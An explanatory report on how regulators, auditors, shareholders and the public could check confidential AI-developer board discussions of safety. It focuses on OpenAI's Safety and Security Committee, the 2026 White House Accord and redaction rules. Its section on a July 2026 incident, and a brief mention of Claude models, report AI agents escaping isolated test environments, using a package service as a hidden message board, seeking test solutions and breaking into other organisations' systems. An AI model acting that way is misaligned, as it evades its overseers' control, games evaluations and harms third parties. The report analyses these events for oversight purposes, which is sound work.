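# How Outsiders Can Check Confidential Board Discussions of Safety at AI Developers

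## What would an outsider be checking?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, discuss some of their most important safety questions in board meetings that no outsider attends. Some of these discussions have good reason to stay private. For example, disclosing an unrepaired security flaw would help thieves. But the same privacy can also hide discussions that have no good reason to be confidential. The problem is how a regulator, auditor, shareholder or member of the public could confirm that a private discussion of safety covered only matters that may be confidential, without learning what the directors said. The answer depends largely on which of several similar-sounding claims the outsider wants to confirm.

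### Boards, committees and the duty of confidentiality

A board of directors is the group with final responsibility for running a company. OpenAI, Anthropic and many other American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the *General Corporation Law* places a corporation's business and affairs under the management or direction of its board. The board can delegate work to a committee of one or more directors, which can exercise nearly all of the board's powers but cannot change the bylaws or approve steps that the statute reserves for a stockholder vote. If a safety committee of three directors had delegated power over releases, two votes would normally be enough to hold back a new model. A committee can also act without meeting if every member consents in writing, so there may be no discussion for an outsider to check.

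Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's guide to its company law, defines loyalty as acting in good faith for the corporation's best interests, and care as making informed decisions. In *Boardroom Confidentiality Under Focus*, Katz and McIntosh (2014) derive a duty of confidentiality from these duties. They list three kinds of information that directors must protect: commercially valuable information; inside information about finances, operations and strategy; and the board's own deliberations, such as who doubts the chief executive, who opposed an acquisition, and how opinion shifted over several meetings. They argue for protecting deliberations because directors speak freely only if they expect their words to stay private. In a 2005 case involving the Walt Disney Company, a Delaware judge kept documents of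 this kind confidential, partly because the board had adopted a written policy that covered them.

Lawyers differ on how firm directors' duty of confidentiality is. Richards, Layton & Finger (2020), a Delaware law firm, call it well settled, while Practical Law (2021), a legal reference publisher, describes its limits as poorly defined. Moscow, in *Director Confidentiality*, questions the rule in the *Corporate Director's Guidebook*, a standard manual, that directors must keep secret everything the company has not made public. Moscow argues that little legal authority supports so broad a rule, and that in many situations sharing information does not harm the company or has its consent. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a duty can be well settled in its core cases even if its limits are unclear.

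For outside checking, the most important question is where directors' duty of confidentiality ends. Where no contract or policy covers a disclosure, Katz and McIntosh treat it as a matter of business judgment, which leaves the choice with the board. A board that invites someone in to check its meetings probably does not breach the duty, though a single director who talks to a journalist may well do so. The company can also agree to a simple confirmation that a meeting kept within agreed limits, which reveals very little.

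### Why there is no list of permitted topics

Public bodies start from the opposite position, that meetings are open unless the law allows them to be closed. The U.S. Congress' *Government in the Sunshine Act* (1976) opens the meetings of certain federal agencies to public observation, but lists ten grounds for closing all or part of a meeting, including trade secrets, personal privacy and litigation. State laws are similar. The Code of Virginia's *Closed meetings authorized for certain limited purposes*, a typical example, allows closed sessions "only for the following purposes". A closed session is a meeting, or part of one, that excludes the public, and a permitted topic is a subject the rules allow the body to discuss there. These laws rest on the premise, put most bluntly in the State of California's *Ralph M. Brown Act*, that people who delegate authority to officials keep the right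 to know what those officials do with it.

Company directors do not get their authority from the public. The Sunshine Act applies only to federal agencies headed by a group of members, most of whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms, and no similar law requires private companies to open their board meetings. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose charters also commit them to a stated public benefit. That status broadens what their directors must consider, but it does not give the public a right to attend board meetings.

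No statute lists the topics that an AI developer's board may discuss in private, because a company's board has no duty of openness and may discuss anything in private. Lists of permitted topics come from open-meetings law, where they serve as exceptions to such a duty. Anyone who wants to apply one to an AI developer must first get it written, whether by a legislature, in the company's charter, in a contract with an auditor or in a policy that the board publishes. The source of the list also determines what a breach would mean. A board that departed from its own published policy would, at least at first, only have broken a promise, whereas an agency that goes beyond its permitted topics breaks the law.

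### A meeting with five items

An invented example makes the possible claims easier to tell apart. The safety committee of an AI developer meets in closed session and takes up five items:

1. Test results showing that an unreleased model has a dangerous cyber capability: it can break into well-defended computer networks.
2. An unpatched weakness in the storage of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy in order to run it.
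3. The model's release date, which management wants to set against a rival's.
4. The resignation of the employee who leads safety work.
5. Legal advice on a report about a recent incident.

Suppose the company has published a list of permitted topics and all five items fall within it. Whether each of them should be on the list is a separate question.

The *scope claim* is that everything the committee discussed was a permitted topic. Under the Code of Virginia, members of the state's public bodies certify something close to this after a closed meeting. If the directors spend ten minutes, between the test results and the resignation, on how to answer a hostile newspaper article, the scope claim is false, because nothing on the list of permitted topics covers press relations. This is so even if the minutes, the official written summary of the meeting, accurately list the article as a sixth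 item and nobody tampers with them.

The *completeness claim* is that the record covers everything the committee discussed. In the earlier example of the meeting with five items, the secretary might leave the resignation out of the minutes to spare the departing employee. The scope claim would still hold, because the directors kept to permitted topics throughout, but the record would be incomplete.

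The *integrity claim* is that nobody has altered the record since the secretary made it. The minutes without the resignation pass this test, because the resignation was missing from the start and nobody has changed them since. Another set of minutes might cover all five items, all of them permitted, and still fail because an executive opened the file a month after the meeting and changed "dangerous" to "notable" in the entry on the test results.

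A *reasons rule* instead limits the grounds on which directors may decide and leaves them free to discuss what they like. OpenAI's directors work under such a rule when they decide questions of safety and security. Suppose the invented committee may not weigh profit in a safety decision, and it approves the release despite the test results because the rival will launch in the same week. The directors have broken the rule, even though the release date was a permitted topic and the minutes are complete and unaltered. The committee that strayed into discussing the newspaper article, by contrast, may have followed the rule by deciding about the release on safety grounds alone. Reasons are also harder to check than topics, since a director can talk about safety and vote with the rival in mind.

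Outsiders mostly care about the scope claim, but anyone who tests it by reading a record also needs the integrity and completeness claims. Let D be the set of matters discussed, R the matters in the original record, R′ the matters in today's record, and P the permitted topics. A reviewer who finds nothing improper in today's record has established that every matter in it is permitted (R′ ⊆ P). To conclude that every matter discussed was permitted (D ⊆ P), the reviewer also needs to know that the list of matters has not changed (R′ = R, which integrity guarantees) and that the original record left nothing out (D ⊆ R, which is completeness). Without completeness, the board could have discussed a forbidden topic that nobody wrote down. An outsider who relies instead on someone who was in the room has to trust that person's memory and honesty.

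The scope, completeness and integrity claims could all be true even if the board failed to discuss the safety matters that it should have, for example if the directors spent the whole session on the legal advice and never opened the test results. Delaware law approaches that kind of failure through the duty of loyalty. The State of Delaware explains that directors must make good-faith efforts to ensure that the company has policies for obeying the laws that apply to it, and to monitor whether senior managers follow them. Checking oversight requires a list of topics that the board must discuss, which is different from the list used in a scope check to look for things that should be absent.

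### Four kinds of outsider

A regulator with legal power to demand documents could see the most. Katz and McIntosh advise boards to expressly allow legally required disclosures in their confidentiality policies, with advance notice to the board, so the duty of confidentiality would not prevent this. The regulator could read the minutes of the invented meeting and compare each item with the list. It would then know what the committee discussed, and the company would have to trust it to protect what it read, including the details of the storage weakness.

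A company could sign a contract that lets an auditor read the full record or sit in the meeting. The auditor could disclose only a signed statement that the committee kept to permitted topics, with a description of the evidence. Everyone else would then depend on the auditor's independence, which is open to doubt when the company selects and pays the auditor.

Shareholders differ in whether a director may share confidential board information with them. Funds affiliated with the investor Carl Icahn held less than 2% of Illumina, a gene-sequencing company, and fought for three seats on its board, winning one. The new director passed confidential and privileged company information to the funds, which used it to draft a lawsuit against current and former Illumina directors. In January 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that the director had no right to share it. *The Limits on Sharing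 Confidential Information with Activists* (Weinstein, Richter and colleagues, 2024) describes the two situations in which Delaware courts allow such sharing. In the first, the shareholder has the votes or a contractual right to put a director on the board. In the second, the director controls the shareholder or owes it fiduciary duties. Nominating a candidate who then wins an election is not enough. Even directors who are allowed to share information can be liable for breach of duty if they do, according to an opinion from the Delaware Courts.

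Under these rules, a large investor with a contractual board seat at the invented company could hear about all five items from its own director. A pension fund with a small holding is also a shareholder, but it would hear about none of them that way, so only the pension fund needs a method of checking from outside.

A company can safely show the public less than it can show any other outsiders, because rivals and attackers will see whatever it publishes. Even an agenda may reveal too much. A thief who read the heading "weakness in the storage of model weights" would know where to look. The company might instead publish the number of items and the category of each, say two on security and one each on commercial plans, personnel and legal advice. Readers would then need some reason to believe that the items had been categorized correctly.

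### The committee meetings due by January 2027

These questions have become pressing because the leading American developers have promised to hold such meetings. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a run of incidents that preceded the signing, including four in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then got into other organisations' systems without authorisation.

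The Accord has four layers. Each company is to run internal controls on its models, assign an internal team to check that the controls work, and have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them. The fourth layer is an independent board committee. According to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the committee is to "oversee and receive reports from" the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure the company fixes any problems they find. The Accord has no legal force and carries no penalties, though Trump called it morally binding.

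*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies made a softer commitment about the board committee. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they "will aim" to have the committee meet by the same January date to review compliance with the Accord. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A committee that meets in late January, perhaps a month after the company hired its auditor, may have no completed audit to review.

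Nothing in the four layers lets an outsider see that meeting. The teams and the auditors report to the committee, but no term requires anyone to release an agenda, minutes or a signed statement to outsiders. The National Law Review, a legal news publication, points out that the companies need not publish the audit reports, and that the Accord leaves open how the committee should operate and what it must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. The external auditor is the only outsider with a role under the Accord, and that role is to assess the controls on the models, not the directors' discussions of those controls. The Accord also doesn't list permitted topics, so a company that wanted to make a scope claim about its January meeting would have to write the list itself.

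## What can outsiders learn today about these discussions?

Outsiders can learn a fair amount about the powers of OpenAI's safety committee but very little about its discussions. They know who chairs it, that it can halt the release of a model, and that it has twice formally asked for a delay, but not which models it delayed or why. OpenAI's agreements with regulators do not require it to publish an agenda or minutes. OpenAI is still the natural place to start, because two state attorneys general negotiated with it over its governance and made the terms public.

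### OpenAI's rule about reasons

Since October 2025, OpenAI has consisted of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a for-profit public benefit corporation that the nonprofit controls, OpenAI Group PBC. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, each reviewed the plan for this structure before agreeing not to object. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of human work, benefits all of humanity, so the attorney general represents everyone, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) points out. A state attorney general therefore has the clearest legal standing of any outsider to ask what OpenAI's directors are doing.

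Both attorneys general obtained a list of commitments in return for not objecting. The California Attorney General (2025) set them out in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI dated 27 October. Under one commitment, the PBC's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest". This rule also covers every decision members of the safety committee make in that role. Delaware obtained the same commitment.

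The Foundation owns a stake in the PBC that was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, and it will receive more shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Under the rule, directors may not weigh that money in a safety decision, even though the Foundation would spend it on charity. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the change, warns that the promise of extra shares could still bias the committee toward speed.

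A director could act on such a bias without mentioning money. OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director could therefore defend an early release as serving the mission, sincerely or not.

It is also unclear when the rule applies. The memorandum counts all decisions of the safety committee as safety and security issues but does not otherwise define the phrase. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase, according to a second report from the coalition, Not For Private Gain (2026). If managers treated a change in how they test unreleased models as an engineering matter, the directors might never apply the rule to it, and nobody outside the company would know.

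The memorandum has no list of permitted topics, so OpenAI has made no scope claim under it that an outsider could test.

### What the memorandum makes visible

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which belongs to the Foundation's board and not the PBC's, oversees the safety and security of model development and release. It can require the PBC to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum also requires a contract between the Foundation and the PBC that gives the SSC an effective right of approval over the PBC's actions on safety and security.

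The details of these powers are in two documents that OpenAI has not published. One is a written consent of 15 September 2024, in which the nonprofit's directors set out the committee's authority. The other is the contract between the Foundation and the PBC, which OpenAI must give to the California Attorney General, along with any material amendment.

The chair of the SSC is best placed to observe the PBC's board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, holds the post. The chair must sit on the Foundation's board and may not be a director of the PBC, but has the right to attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees. The chair also receives all the information PBC directors regularly receive, and anything else they receive about AI safety and security.

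This makes Kolter the closest thing to an outside witness in the agreement, but he is an outsider only to the PBC. He is a director of the organization that controls it and owes that organization duties of loyalty and care. The memorandum does not require him to report to the public on what he hears or to sign a statement that a discussion kept within limits. It also does not give anyone a similar right to observe the SSC's own meetings.

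Under the memorandum, senior members of OpenAI's PBC must be available to meet with the California Attorney General every quarter, and members of the Foundation board's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. OpenAI and the Attorney General's office set the agenda in advance, and OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations and its progress toward the mission. The memorandum does not mention meetings with the SSC. The Attorney General could raise a safety decision with those who attend, but they may not have been present when the SSC discussed it.

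The Attorney General may hire outside experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review major transactions that require 21 days' notice. These include a change in who controls the PBC, a change to its mission and a move of its headquarters out of California. This provision does not cover the cost of an expert who examines how the SSC handled a dangerous model.

The main provision for the general public requires the PBC to publish, at least once a year, "fully public reports" that demonstrate its progress toward its mission. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so the first report was due around the end of October 2026. None had appeared when Not For Private Gain reviewed the agreement in September, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has met the deadline since.

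Even if the report comes out on time, it might not help much, because the memorandum does not require it to mention the SSC. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to use the report to explain what counts as a safety and security decision, and when and how the SSC has required safeguards or delayed models. It also asks what staff and money the committee has, and how the committee learned of safety incidents. Answers would show whether the committee is active and well informed, but not what else it discussed.

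### Kolter's testimony and the 2023 precedent

The most specific public information about the SSC's work comes from Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against its chief executive, Sam Altman, and others. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, its requests for information or more data before its final review had also caused delays. Kolter said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

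Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than receive briefings, because he was in a position to know and was speaking under oath. But he gave too few details for outsiders to match the two requests to particular models. The delays may also have come before the October 2025 agreement, since the committee already had the power to delay releases in 2024. His word "requested" doesn't make clear whether the committee ordered the delays or asked management to agree to them.

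Two years earlier, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) explained that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee would receive reports on models after release. The committee had already reviewed the test results for o1, which OpenAI launched that month. OpenAI also published the five areas in which the committee had made recommendations after a 90-day review. Outsiders can infer from this what is usually on the committee's agenda, but not what happened at any given meeting.

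In an earlier dispute over OpenAI's leadership, outsiders who wanted to know whether the directors had been arguing about safety had to rely on what the company chose to summarize. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, after most employees threatened to leave, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The reconstituted board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary that attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety or security. It did not publish a full account of the evidence.

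### What the September 2026 review could confirm

The September 2026 report from Not For Private Gain is the most systematic attempt by outsiders to check OpenAI's commitments. Tyler Whitmer and two colleagues at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology wrote it with two staff members of Encode AI, an advocacy group. They used public information to rate OpenAI's compliance with each of 20 provisions of the agreements.

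They rated five of the 20 as compliant. Four concern facts that anyone can look up or that rest on formal documents: the location of the headquarters, the Foundation's controlling shares, the wording of the mission and the publication of OpenAI's charter of principles. The fifth is the SSC's power to require safeguards and halt releases. The evidence for it is Kolter's testimony, and without the lawsuit they would have had little basis for that rating.

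They could only presume compliance with eight more, including the SSC's contractual right of approval, its chair's right to observe PBC meetings, and the regular meetings with the attorneys general; they had seen no sign of a breach but had little or no direct evidence of compliance. They called three provisions potentially noncompliant: the reasons rule, the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and the requirement that most PBC directors be independent. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain, or not yet due.

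The provisions that bear most directly on board discussions compare as follows.

| Provision | Who gains access | What they can learn | Rating in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons rule | No outsider | The text of the rule, but not the directors' reasons | Potentially noncompliant |
| SSC's right of approval | California Attorney General | The contract and material amendments | Presumed compliant |
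| SSC's power to halt releases | The public, through a trial | Two formal requests for delay | Compliant |
| Chair's right to observe | The SSC's chair | PBC board and committee meetings, and related information | Presumed compliant |
| Regular meetings | California Attorney General | Information on operations and the mission | Presumed compliant |
| Annual report | The public | Progress toward the mission | To be determined |

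The doubts about the reasons rule rest mainly on safety incidents. These are weak evidence of the directors' motives, because a board that cared only about the mission could still misjudge a new kind of risk, and one that was thinking about profit could avoid incidents by luck. The rating is best treated as a reason to ask for the record of how the directors decided.

Several unpublished documents would help answer the authors' questions. They include the 2024 consent, the contract on the SSC's approval right, and an agreement on the staff and services that the PBC must give the nonprofit. OpenAI has also not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, or who sits on the PBC board's required committees for audit and risk, pay and nominations. These documents set out powers and duties, so OpenAI could probably release most of their contents without revealing what any director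 said in a meeting.

OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe to release, but the framework was out of date when the paper was written. The current version dated from April 2025, before the restructuring, so it did not reflect the SSC's place in the nonprofit or the powers that the attorneys general had secured for the committee. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the framework.

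### Two accounts of the committee's independence

OpenAI presents the SSC as a strong and independent overseer. When the OpenAI Foundation announced a new member in September 2026, it said the committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. The Foundation added that its governance is stronger with people who are prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. Kolter's testimony that the committee delayed models and met no resistance gives this account some support.

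Critics doubt that the committee has the capacity to use its powers well. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although it had hired people to make grants. The committee's members are part-time directors who may depend on the company for most of their information, so even a committee that is fully independent in law can miss a problem that nobody reports to it.

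The coalition also cites testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. The coalition takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not see the nonprofit as an overseer. But Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may not have had oversight in mind.

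Outsiders can more easily establish the overlap between the two boards. According to the critical *OpenAI Report Card*, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors, Kolter and the new member, Paul Christiano, do not also sit on the PBC's board. Christiano is a researcher who led OpenAI's alignment work until 2021. Any other member of the SSC must therefore sit on both boards. Such a member could hear the commercial case for a release at a PBC meeting and then have to disregard it at an SSC meeting, which makes it even harder for outsiders to judge compliance with the reasons rule.

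Christiano's appointment, about six weeks before the deadline, fulfilled the commitment to name a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. He is also a non-voting observer on the PBC's board, so at least two people who are not PBC directors can now follow its discussions. Christiano advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models, but this does not let the government observe the committee. The OpenAI Foundation states that in his government role he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

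### What did the committee know about the Hugging Face incident?

An incident in July 2026 is the best test of what outsiders can learn. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running as agents, programs that act on their own to complete a task, and were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. The test environment was supposed to be isolated from the internet, but the models escaped through Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages to the environment, and went looking for the test's solutions.

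In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes several occasions on which staff noticed something wrong before the break-in:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call team advised that they did not need to stop it.
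- On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, staff found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and began repairs.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. Agents found another way out the next day, and from 11 to 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI connected its own models to the break-in on 20 July and disclosed it the next day. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its review of the incident had "oversight from the Safety and Security Committee" and that it was regularly briefing the committee on new infrastructure restrictions and their effects. The technical report adds that response teams reported regularly to executive leadership and that the investigation and repairs went through the company's established safety governance processes.

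OpenAI says the SSC was informed and involved from the time of the disclosure. Outsiders have much less information about the two months before it. After the technical report came out, Not For Private Gain still could not tell whether the SSC had played any role in the events that led to the break-in, or whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier failures to contain the agents.

According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or grasp the significance of the agents' communication in early July, so they are unlikely to have explained it to the directors. But staff had discovered the compromise of Artifactory by 5 July, and someone could have reported it to the SSC before the tests resumed.

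Outsiders can't tell whether nobody warned the SSC about the compromise or whether the SSC heard about it and accepted the restart. The first would point to a failure of internal reporting, and the second to a poor decision by the directors. The public record supports neither conclusion, even though OpenAI has published the time of the first message-board post, 17:06 UTC on 12 May.

This gap is not mainly due to protecting security secrets. OpenAI described how the agents exploited particular flaws, information a company might want to withhold until it has fixed them. The dates when the SSC received reports about the agents would be far less useful to an attacker and would not reveal what any director said.

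OpenAI let outsiders investigate the incident. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, helped validate OpenAI's understanding of what the agents had done. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, assessed the models' behavior. By OpenAI's description, this work covered technical events and not the board's oversight. The four outside groups in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced in November, are also to evaluate technical matters (model alignment, safeguards and monitoring) rather than the board's oversight.

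Public officials have had trouble getting more. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry and complained that OpenAI had redacted parts of its report. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office called the company's answers insufficient because it had not released the logs of the models' activity. In November California sued the Foundation and the PBC, alleging that they had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages. The Attorney General's right to quarterly meetings had evidently not given the office all the information it wanted about the incidents. The case may yet produce evidence about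 the committee, as *Musk v. Altman* did.

Employees are another possible source, but an uncertain one. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the incident investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports conflicting explanations. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and shown a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the firings to METR or to the incident. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR.

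The public evidence does not show which account is right. In an open letter, the three dismissed people wrote that the way the company was discussing their dismissal had made current employees afraid to speak. If so, outsiders will find it harder to learn even what staff told the committee. Staff who brief directors know what they presented and what they were asked, but may not know what the directors said after the staff left the room.

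### Other developers

Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, though the coalition considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. Outsiders would also want to know when Anthropic's and Meta's boards learned of these incidents and how they responded.

Anthropic's distinctive feature is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. This power is more like the OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint the PBC's board than Kolter's right to attend meetings. If trustees lost confidence in directors they had chosen, they could replace them. But the power to choose directors does not by itself let trustees hear the board's discussions or read the minutes, and it gives the public no information about either. If Anthropic did give trustees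 that access, their lack of a financial stake would make them more credible witnesses than most people inside the company.

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Nvidia are listed on the stock market. American securities rules require listed companies to disclose each year how many meetings the board held and what role it plays in overseeing risk. Investors can use these disclosures to find out which committee is responsible for a type of risk. Companies do not have to disclose the topics of each meeting, so an investor could read that a committee oversees AI risk without learning whether it ever discussed a particular model.

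## Which safety matters have a good claim to secrecy?

Six grounds cover most of what an AI developer's board could reasonably keep private about safety: trade secrets, security weaknesses, hazardous technical detail, classified information, legal advice and personal matters. Most of these grounds eventually expire. A release date stops being sensitive once the release happens, while instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous could do harm for decades. Anyone listing the topics a board may keep secret needs to know how long each ground lasts and which part of a discussion it covers.

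### Trade secrets

Under US federal law, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also have independent economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. This definition comes from the Economic Espionage Act, which Congress passed in 1996 and amended in 2016. It covers almost any kind of business or technical information, including plans and methods.

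A trade secret has no fixed term. It ends when the owner publishes it or stops guarding it, or when it becomes generally known. Rivals may also lawfully discover it for themselves, for example by taking apart a product they have bought.

Training methods easily meet both conditions. If a developer finds a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, a rival that learned the method could save a great deal of money. Other companies are working on the same problems and may soon find the method themselves, but until they do, the developer has a strong claim to keep it secret.

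Evaluation results have a weaker claim to secrecy. A rival that learns an unreleased model's score on a hacking test finds out that such a score is possible and roughly how far behind it is, but not how to catch up. Once the model is on sale, customers can run many similar tests themselves, though usually not on a version without safeguards. A bad result may hurt the company's reputation, but the company would struggle to fit that harm into the federal definition, because embarrassment is not know-how that a competitor could use.

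Release plans have a good claim to secrecy because a competitor that knew the date could bring its own launch forward. That claim ends once the release makes the date public.

Even a strong trade-secret claim is mainly a reason not to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the testers they hire to break into their systems. If the recipient signs a confidentiality agreement, the information legally remains a trade secret. The paper accepts that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential, so it proposes that independent experts examine them privately and publish their conclusions.

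### Security weaknesses and hazardous detail

A security weakness has a good claim to secrecy if an attacker could use the description before the company fixes it. The harm could be severe, since a thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without any safeguards. But the claim should normally end soon after the fix. Security researchers already set deadlines for disclosure. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, generally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. OpenAI described the flaws behind the Hugging Face break-in the month after it happened. Some weaknesses, particularly those in hardware design, take much longer to fix, and deadlines should allow for that.

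Hazardous technical detail could help someone cause serious harm even if the company's own systems were secure. An example is a step in making a biological weapon that a model worked out during a test. The case for secrecy depends on how much the disclosure would add to what a malicious reader could already find. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) uses a similar comparison. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information from a model if people can get substantially the same information from a source other than an AI model.

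This reason for secrecy can last indefinitely in biology, where nobody can fix the weakness that a weapon exploits, but it weakens for hacking techniques as defenders update their software. In both fields, it is a much stronger reason to withhold a method than to withhold the finding that a model can carry it out. Disclosing that a model can break into well-defended networks warns potential victims and gives attackers little practical help, though it might give them a reason to try to steal the model.

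### Classified information, legal advice and personal matters

A company cannot classify its own discussions. Under Executive Order 13526 (2009), only authorized officials can classify information, and only if the government owns, produces or controls it. The official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do to national security and must set a date or event for declassification, normally within 25 years. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. A board would need to cite classification as its reason for secrecy if, for example, an intelligence agency warned it about a plot to steal model weights.

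Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Without it, an opponent in a lawsuit could read the company's own assessment of its weak points, and directors might stop asking for candid advice. The privilege doesn't expire, but the company can waive it and may lose it by showing the advice to an outsider, so it has reason to hesitate before letting even a trusted auditor read that part of its record. The Supreme Court said in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a board can't make a safety failure secret by asking a lawyer about it.

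Personal matters include an employee's health and family life, and unproven accusations of misconduct. No single legal test covers them all, but the usual approach is to weigh the intrusion on the person against the public's interest in knowing. The claim to secrecy belongs mostly to the person rather than the company, so that person's consent to disclosure can end it. A resignation may be only partly personal. For example, if the head of safety left because directors ignored a warning, the warning is a safety matter.

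### What the law lets developers remove from documents

SB 53 comes closest to an official list of grounds for secrecy about AI safety. It requires companies that develop the most capable models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. They may redact these documents where "necessary" to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law.

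A developer that uses this permission must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. A company might write "one paragraph removed: describes an unrepaired flaw", or only "removed for cybersecurity" if the longer note would help an attacker. The California Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document.

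But nobody has to approve a redaction beforehand, and the clause does not give any official a right to see what the developer removed. The Attorney General would need another legal power, such as a subpoena, to check whether a redaction was necessary. The developer also initially decides what counts as "national security", whether or not any official has classified the information.

It is unclear whether a developer can remove other companies' secrets. Martinez (2025) notes that the clause protects only the developer's own trade secrets, although a developer may also hold a supplier's secrets under a confidentiality agreement. The developer could argue that other laws require it to remove the supplier's secrets, but it is uncertain how much that argument would cover.

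California's 2026 legislative session does not appear to have changed the clause, although it produced dozens of AI and privacy bills, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Two of the new laws concern auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes a framework for independent audits of AI systems and a state registry of auditors.

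New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's redaction clause almost word for word, including the five-year rule. The original version, as JD Supra describes it, would also have let developers redact material to protect the privacy of employees or customers, or to prevent the release of "confidential information". The last ground would have been a large loophole, because a company can make nearly anything confidential by adopting a policy. The amendment closed that loophole but also removed the express protection for employees' privacy.

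The European Union's approach gives the public less information and the regulator more. Companies can sign a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, which the European Commission describes as small in number. These signatories need to publish summaries of their safety documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards if published, as well as "sensitive commercial information", a broader category than trade secrets. The provision on publication does not require them to describe or justify what they removed.

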